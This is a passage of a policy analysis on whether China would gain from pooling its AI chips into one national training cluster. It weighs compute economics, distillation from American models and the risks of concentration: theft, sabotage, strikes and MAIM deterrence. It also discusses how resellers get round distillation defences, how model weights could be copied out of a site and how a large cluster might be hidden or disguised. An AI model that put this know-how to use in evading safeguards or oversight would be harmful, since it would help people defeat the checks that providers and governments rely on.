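However, a Chinese lab would probably need more operations than Anthropic to get the same result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic keeps many of its methods secret, so rivals can't simply copy them.

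"Most" could also leave out the strongest models. In a forum comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models might have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov used a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5 and guessed that a larger model planned for 2027 would need about 1.5 × 10^27. These are rough guesses, and Nesov had just lowered earlier ones in response to Kaplan's disclosure. If they are about right, Horinger would need almost five months to train a model like Fable 5 and two years to train the 2027 model, which a pooled cluster of 900,000 H100e could train in about 65 days. The case for pooling is therefore much stronger for the next generation of models than for the current one.

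### Where the rest of a lab's compute goes

A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 94 million H100-hours, which would cost $190 million at $2 an hour. In 2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for that year at about $9 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024. One such run would have cost about 2% of the $9 billion.

Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. It used press reports of OpenAI's total cloud spending and its own estimates for the final training runs of models released between April 2024 and March 2025. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

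Final runs are a small share of research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai too, according to Epoch AI. It argues that companies at the frontier have to spend heavily on experiments because they don't know which of many plausible directions will work. A follower can skip some of that work by watching what the leaders release. A pooled Chinese project that only wanted to catch up could therefore put a larger share of its chips into the final run. If it wanted to overtake the American labs, it would also need a large budget for experiments.

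Post-training has become the largest single use of compute. In the SemiAnalysis projection that Qian cites, it takes 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in late 2026, compared with 7% for pre-training. The remaining 38% is close to Dylan Patel's figure of 40% for inference. SemiAnalysis probably counts many experiments under the stage of training they are meant to improve. Otherwise, its figure of 67% for pre-training in early 2024 would be hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments.

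The two labs had a combined 2.9 million H100e or so at the end of 2025. At the late-2026 shares, about 205,000 H100e of that fleet would go to pre-training and 1.6 million to post-training. The real numbers are higher because the labs' fleets have grown since. Pre-training still needs a cluster much smaller than their total fleets, and much of post-training can run at other sites.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect an entire AI ecosystem more than they affect individual training runs. A country short of chips can usually find enough for one important run, but it then has fewer left for the experiments before the run, the reinforcement learning after it and the users of the finished model. Putting more chips into the run would make that shortage worse.

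### Evidence that larger runs still pay

Reinforcement learning has recently improved some models more than a bigger pre-training run did. Developers measure pre-training by its loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of capability tests.

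| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored well below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kourabi and Patel likewise wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that the major gains were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning.

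Pre-training has since started to improve again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except with GPT-4.5, and then fell sharply by GPT-6.2. The evaluation organisation METR estimates that this loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but the models' measured capabilities have not sped up as much.

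It is unclear how much of this improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI used only a small amount of text to measure the loss, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this. If larger runs did cause much of the improvement, a giant cluster would be more useful to China now than in 2024 or 2025.

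Some experiments are also useful only when they are large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Dividing a model into experts might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that could run only the small test might drop the idea.

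A test of 10^25 operations would take 51 days on 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, five days at Horinger and ten hours on a cluster of 900,000 H100e. The time saved is a good reason to have several clusters of Horinger's size, but a weaker reason to build one ten times as large, because a lab can wait five days for an important result. The larger cluster would have a clear advantage only for ideas whose value doesn't show in tests below 10^26 operations.

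### How much work the labs repeat

A merged project could also avoid training several similar models from scratch. Qian notes that Chinese and American labs pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet text, and that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data. Several Chinese labs are therefore using compute to teach their models many of the same things. If six labs each did a run of 10^26 operations, a merged project could use the same compute for one run six times as large, or train one shared model at the original size and use the other five-sixths for experiments.

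The compute that could be saved on final training runs is small compared with what a giant cluster could do. At 30% utilisation, the 298 million H100e-hours of training a year in Corvino's study for ChinaTalk come to about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, which 900,000 H100e could do in two weeks. A pooled cluster would therefore have to take most of its computing time from other uses.

Repeated experiments probably waste more, but there is no public measure of how much. Labs rarely publish their failures, so one lab may spend weeks on an idea that a rival has already abandoned. Some repetition is useful, because a method that works for one team may fail with another model or chip. A merged project would also have reason to repeat its most important experiments.

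A simple model of research shows how much overlap there would have to be for pooling to pay. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose four equal labs gave all their chips to one of them. With four times the compute and the same researchers, that lab would progress about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). If the four labs had stayed separate, their combined progress would have ranged from one lab's, if they all did the same work, to four times that, if they never repeated one another and shared every result.

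By this formula, giving the chips to one lab helps only if the four labs were producing less than 1.9 labs' worth of different results. Moving the researchers along with the chips would raise progress fourfold, as long as the larger organisation worked as well as the small ones. This matters in China because research teams there are small. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. The exponents are only one researcher's estimate, but the formula shows why a planner who pooled the chips without the researchers would get much less than the hardware total suggests.

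### What separate labs find

A small budget can push a lab to try ideas that a lab with a larger budget would avoid. Epoch AI gives two examples from DeepSeek, MLA and GRPO. MLA compresses what a model has to keep in memory about the text it has already processed. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt at a task against other attempts at the same task, so the developer does not need a second model to judge them. A company with a far larger training run may prefer proven methods because a failure would cost it much more. The managers of a single national run would have the same reason to be cautious.

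The evidence does not show that labs with less compute innovate faster overall. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect this, since labs with more compute can run more experiments. ChinaTalk also judges that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. Qian adds that researchers at Chinese labs are less free to test new ideas because compute is short, which makes the labs less attractive to work for. Giving each lab more compute would ease this problem, but giving it all to one lab would help that lab's researchers and leave those at other labs worse off.

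Dividing compute among several labs also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If an approach has a 20% chance of working, a single project that relies on it fails 80% of the time. Four labs trying different approaches, each with an independent 20% chance, would have a 59% chance of at least one success. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train on Ascend chips in 2025, which delayed its work but did not stop Moonshot or Alibaba. In practice, the labs' chances of success are less independent than this because they read the same papers and depend on the same few chip suppliers.

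A national project could keep some of these benefits by having several teams compete. Six labs could take turns using 900,000 H100e for two months of the year each, which would be enough for each to do a training run of 1.4 × 10^27 operations. The labs would still need chips for experiments and users during the other ten months, and someone would have to decide the order of their turns.

One large run could also weaken competition over products if it displaced many smaller models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that China benefits from using AI across its factories, where the systems generate data that developers can use to improve later models. It also says export controls are poorly suited to stopping this, partly because open models reduce the compute companies need to use AI effectively.

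### Sharing results without sharing chips

Chinese labs already pool much of what they learn by publishing it, as DeepSeek did with sparse attention. Sharing a method is worth more than sharing the chips used to develop it, because any number of labs can use the method at once.

Open weights, the released parameters of a finished model, let another team start from the result of a large pre-training run without repeating it. The Shenzhen engineers who post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs could not have pre-trained it on the same cluster in a reasonable time. Post-training now takes up much of the leading labs' compute, and many teams could do this work at different sites, each improving the same base model in a different way.

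Open release can also save Chinese chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argues that the chip shortage helps explain why Chinese labs publish their weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2 became very slow soon after its 2025 launch because the company could not keep up with demand. Foreign hosting services with Nvidia chips could run the model for their own customers, leaving the chips in China that would have served those users free for other work. But Moonshot earns less when other companies host its model, and would have less money to pay for the next one.

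Publication leaves out much of what a rival would need. A lab can release weights and a technical report without releasing its training data, failed experiments or the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning. The weights also don't help much with training a larger model, which needs a new run.

American labs can read the same papers and download the same weights. As Epoch AI points out, if both sides gain equally from a new method, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap. Open publication reduces the benefit of merging Chinese labs, but it does little to close the gap with the United States. Chinese labs would narrow the gap more by sharing methods only with each other, but they would lose the worldwide use that open models have brought.

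### What a 13-month lead implies for pooling

The Institute for Progress estimated that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Based on the past relationship between compute and capability, it calculated that this advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It measured capability with an Epoch AI index of model performance, according to Live Trading News.

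The observed lead is shorter, at six or seven months by most estimates. The institute attributes the difference to distillation from American models, which it estimates recovers about 6.5 months, or half of the lead.

The first result gives a rough exchange rate between compute and time. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

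If four equally equipped Chinese labs combined their chips, a 16-fold compute disadvantage would become fourfold, and the expected American lead without distillation would fall from 13 months to 6.5. If the 16-fold figure instead compares the combined compute of each side's leading labs, OpenAI alone would have about 4.5 times as much as a united Chinese project, because it had 28% of the five American labs' compute at the end of 2025. Its expected lead would then be about seven months.

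Distillation would still help a pooled project, but probably by fewer months, because there is less to learn from a leader who is only slightly ahead. If distillation still halved the lead, 6.5 months would shrink to a little over three. Pooling would then gain China about three months compared with today. The remaining lead would be at the low end of the three to six months in *AI 2027*.

These results depend partly on the exchange rate, which treats compute as the cause of past progress, although algorithms improved over the same period. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have recently mattered more, doubling the compute of one run is probably worth less than 3.25 months. Extra compute for experiments could produce better algorithms, so a project that divided its chips as the leading labs do might gain more than one that put them all into a single run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts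 that a leading company will devote about 35% of its compute to experiments and 20% to making training data, with a smaller share for training itself.

The estimate for distillation is the weakest part because it relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments training smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs also gain from following in other ways. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same datasets and practice tasks for perhaps a tenth of the price, and researchers' ideas spread through blog posts and conversation. ChinaTalk also adds about two months to the observed American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release. If the true lead is nearer nine months, either following cuts a 13-month lead by less than half, or the lead without following would be longer than 13 months.

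American labs are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reports that testers' success rate in recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, has argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. The lower end is close to the Institute for Progress's figure of 13 months.

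If the defences against distillation hold, the compute gap will matter more, and so will anything that narrows it. If distillation stopped completely, pooling by four equal labs would be worth 6.5 months under the formula, twice the earlier figure. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because the user can see a model's edits and commands even when its reasoning is hidden, and a Chinese lab can run the code to check which examples are worth learning from.

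## The risks of putting the chips in one place

A single cluster would expose much of China's best compute to one fire, break-in or missile strike. The 900,000 H100e that China might gather in the middle case are a quarter of the compute inside the country and half of the chips suited to a large run. By comparison, Colossus 2 has less than a tenth of the compute that American companies own. The United States could also replace a lost campus much faster. At the output Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Nvidia would need a little over three weeks to make as much compute as Colossus 2 holds, while Huawei would need about a year to make 900,000 H100e.

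Spreading the chips across sites changes the size and frequency of losses more than the average loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each site has a 5% chance each year of a disaster that destroys all its chips. If China kept all its chips at one site, it would have a 5% chance each year of losing them all. With ten equal sites that fail independently, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, but each site would hold only a tenth of the chips. The average yearly loss would be 5% of the chips in both cases.

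Better protection could make a single site the better choice. If guards and spare equipment cut its risk to 1%, the average loss would fall by 80%. The calculation for ten sites no longer holds if one fault can disable them all.

| Failure | Effect of dispersal on the chance of a loss | Effect on the size of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Power or cooling loss | Raises it, because more sites can fail | Reduces it, unless the sites share a grid |
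| Faulty chips or software | None, if the sites have the same supplier | None, if the sites have the same supplier |
| Theft of model weights | Raises it, if each site holds a copy | None |
| Sabotage | Raises it, because there are more ways in | Reduces it, unless the sites share software or a training run |
| Military attack | Probably reduces it, because each site is a less valuable target | Reduces it |

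### Power failures and shared faults

Losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Horinger's backup generators could not quite support four buildings at peak load, so once the fourth opens, Huawei would probably have to switch off some chips if the substation failed.

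A short power cut would delay a training project but damage little hardware. At $2 an hour for each H100e, a day's stoppage on a 900,000 H100e cluster would waste about $43 million of compute, and the run could resume from its last checkpoint. Splitting the run across ten sites could make stoppages more frequent, because in ordinary training every site waits for the others. Using several sites helps with power cuts only if the developer uses a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets the remaining sites carry on.

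Spreading chips across distant sites does not protect against a defect in the chips or their software. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that earlier software faults at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, caused outages around the world, whereas physical damage in 2026 initially caused only local ones. A flaw in the Ascend 950DT would likewise affect every centre that used it, whether the chips were in one large centre or dozens of small ones.

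Buying chips from several suppliers is a better safeguard, and China's existing fleet already comes from many. A new cluster filled with one type of Ascend would lack that protection, though its operator could still limit the damage from bad software by trying each release on a few racks first.

### Theft and sabotage

Every additional site that holds a model's weights gives thieves another chance to copy them, and a copy from a small centre is as useful as one from a giant campus.

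A single site can also restrict how much data leaves it. Over an outgoing link of one megabit per second, a thief would need almost ten months to copy out a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is 3.2 terabytes. Sites that train one model together by ordinary methods cannot set such a limit, because they exchange about 3.2 terabytes at every training step.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites with strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. RAND says operators could build these sites now with proven technology, but it designed them for running finished models. A training campus would be harder to isolate because researchers constantly change the code and inspect results. The think tank IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that important defences against the most capable state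 attackers remain underfunded.

Theft matters less to Chinese labs that publish their model weights. A national project that gathered the country's best chips to overtake the United States would probably keep its model secret, so theft would harm it more.

Saboteurs might damage equipment, corrupt a model during training or plant malicious software, but this is harder to do on a national scale when the hardware is scattered. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that different organisations run different kinds of chips, and that operators could switch machines off once they noticed an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

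But a second site is little help if the same attack works on both. In June 2025, during Iran's 12-day war with Israel, a cyberattack destroyed data at two large Iranian banks, Sepah and Pasargad. An engineer at their software supplier said his team tried the backup site and found "same story there", according to Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says*. If sites share a training run, false corrections from one could also enter every copy of the model.

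Guarding one campus would be much easier than guarding the 52 Chinese centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. A government could vet one workforce, put its best security engineers on one site and cut most outside connections, as in the *AI 2027* scenario. But it could not remove the risk from insiders, and a disloyal administrator at the main site might have access to far more than one at a local centre.

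### Attacks on data centres in the war with Iran

Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran in February. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged by an explosion nearby. The strikes cut power and weakened buildings, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. This was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

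AWS divides each region into at least three zones, separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. It had designed the UAE region to survive the loss of one zone, but the drones knocked out two of the three. The outage disrupted banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline.

More than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers had restored their services in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

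Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in July that they had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported the claim without independent confirmation. Iran has also threatened the one-gigawatt Stargate campus planned in the UAE, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

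Strikes also hit data centres in Iran. The Jerusalem Post reported a strike on Bank Sepah's data centre in Tehran on 11 March, while the bank was processing salaries for the armed forces. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank's services the day before, so it is hard to tell how much of the later outage the strike caused. In early April, another strike damaged a data centre at Sharif University of Technology that supports Iran's AI platform, according to state media cited in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026).

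The AWS strikes show how far apart sites need to be. All the zones in an AWS region lie within 100 km of one another. That separation is enough to protect against a fire or a failed substation, but not against an enemy that can attack the whole area. Horinger and Vnet's campus in Ulanqab are less than 200 km apart, so linking them would give China a larger cluster but not much protection in a war.

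China's compute has many owners, but it is less spread out geographically than that suggests. The eight hubs of the national computing network held more than 80% of the country's specialised AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration, as reported by the Spanish news site OKDiario. An attacker could therefore do serious harm without having to find hundreds of unrelated sites.

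A project could protect its training progress more easily than its chips. A checkpoint, which stores the model and the other records needed to resume training, would take up about 26 terabytes for a model of V4-Pro's size, assuming 16 bytes per parameter. Sending a copy to another province would take roughly 35 minutes at the speed reached in China's CENI network test. After a strike, the developers could continue the run elsewhere only if they had enough chips left.

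One giant campus would be a much more attractive target than any of dozens of smaller sites. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect AI "megacampuses" to become high-value strategic targets. AP notes that the guards, fences and cameras at AWS sites are there to stop intruders, not missiles. China could add air defences, and one campus would be easier to defend against air attack than dozens.

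### Threatening a rival's AI projects

Some analysts think this vulnerability could help keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) might be able to dominate all others. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every state expected this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

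They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but a state would attack before its rival gained an advantage, not in retaliation. States would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. The clearest trigger would be a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. They also recommended building data centres far from cities and giving rivals enough information to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

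Critics doubt that states would know when to sabotage a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI improves gradually, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes the opposite mistake, in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage when China is only preparing a national cloud service. China is in fact planning a national computing network, which makes such a mistake easier to imagine.

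Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without exact red lines. For example, the United States has suggested it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying precisely what would provoke that response. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

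Another objection is that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers can return to a checkpoint, rebuild a data centre or move the training run elsewhere. In war games described in the MIRI essay, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The objection is weaker for a single Chinese cluster, because moving a run requires spare chips and China would have few good ones.

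The objection about escalation is harder to answer. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state might not dare attack a nuclear power's data centres, because the war that followed could be worse than falling behind in AI. Iran's strikes in the Gulf do not settle this, since neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, making deterrence dangerously unstable. A well-guarded Chinese cluster could make deterrence unstable in this way.

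If deterrence worked as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, one giant cluster would make China's AI project both stronger and easier to stop. That could reassure the United States. A commenter defending the proposal under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states might even agree to centralise their compute so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. China would have reason to refuse, because it would risk a larger share of its compute than the United States would and need far longer to replace it.

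The cluster could also provoke threats before any training began. MIRI recommends moving the red line back from automated research to something easier to monitor, such as the concentration of compute that frontier AI needs. Under that rule, filling a site with most of China's good chips would itself cross the line, whatever the government said the site was for.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain by attacking it. China could do the same by keeping several capable sites and a reserve of chips, but this would leave less compute for a single large cluster.

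### How far a large cluster could be hidden

A site with 900,000 H100e would be very hard to conceal. Its chips would need about 1.9 gigawatts at Horinger's ratio of compute to power, and satellite images would show the cooling and power equipment, probably long before the chips were running.

Chips placed underground would still need fans, cooling towers or warm-water outlets at the surface to release their heat. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the largest data centres too big and hot to bury easily, while Wildeford and Delaney think a sufficiently motivated military project might manage it. A planner could also convert a large aluminium smelter, which can draw nearly a gigawatt. Its existing power lines would attract little attention, but the conversion could still be visible because a data centre needs different cooling equipment.

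Smaller sites would be much easier to hide. At Horinger's density, an ordinary-looking data centre with 50 megawatts for computing could hold 24,000 H100e. China would need about 38 such sites to reach 900,000 H100e, and would then have to link them for training. It would therefore lose much of the benefit of having the chips together.

Disguising the purpose of a large site would be easier than hiding the site. OKDiario reports more than 30 computing buildings within three kilometres at Horinger, where Huawei, the state telecom carriers, banks and other companies operate. Satellite images cannot show whether neighbouring buildings share a fast network, or whether their chips are training a model or answering users. Estimates of the chips inside can also be badly wrong, as Epoch AI's first figure for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus was. China might build a very large cluster in full view and leave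 rivals unsure what it was, though they could then assume the worst.
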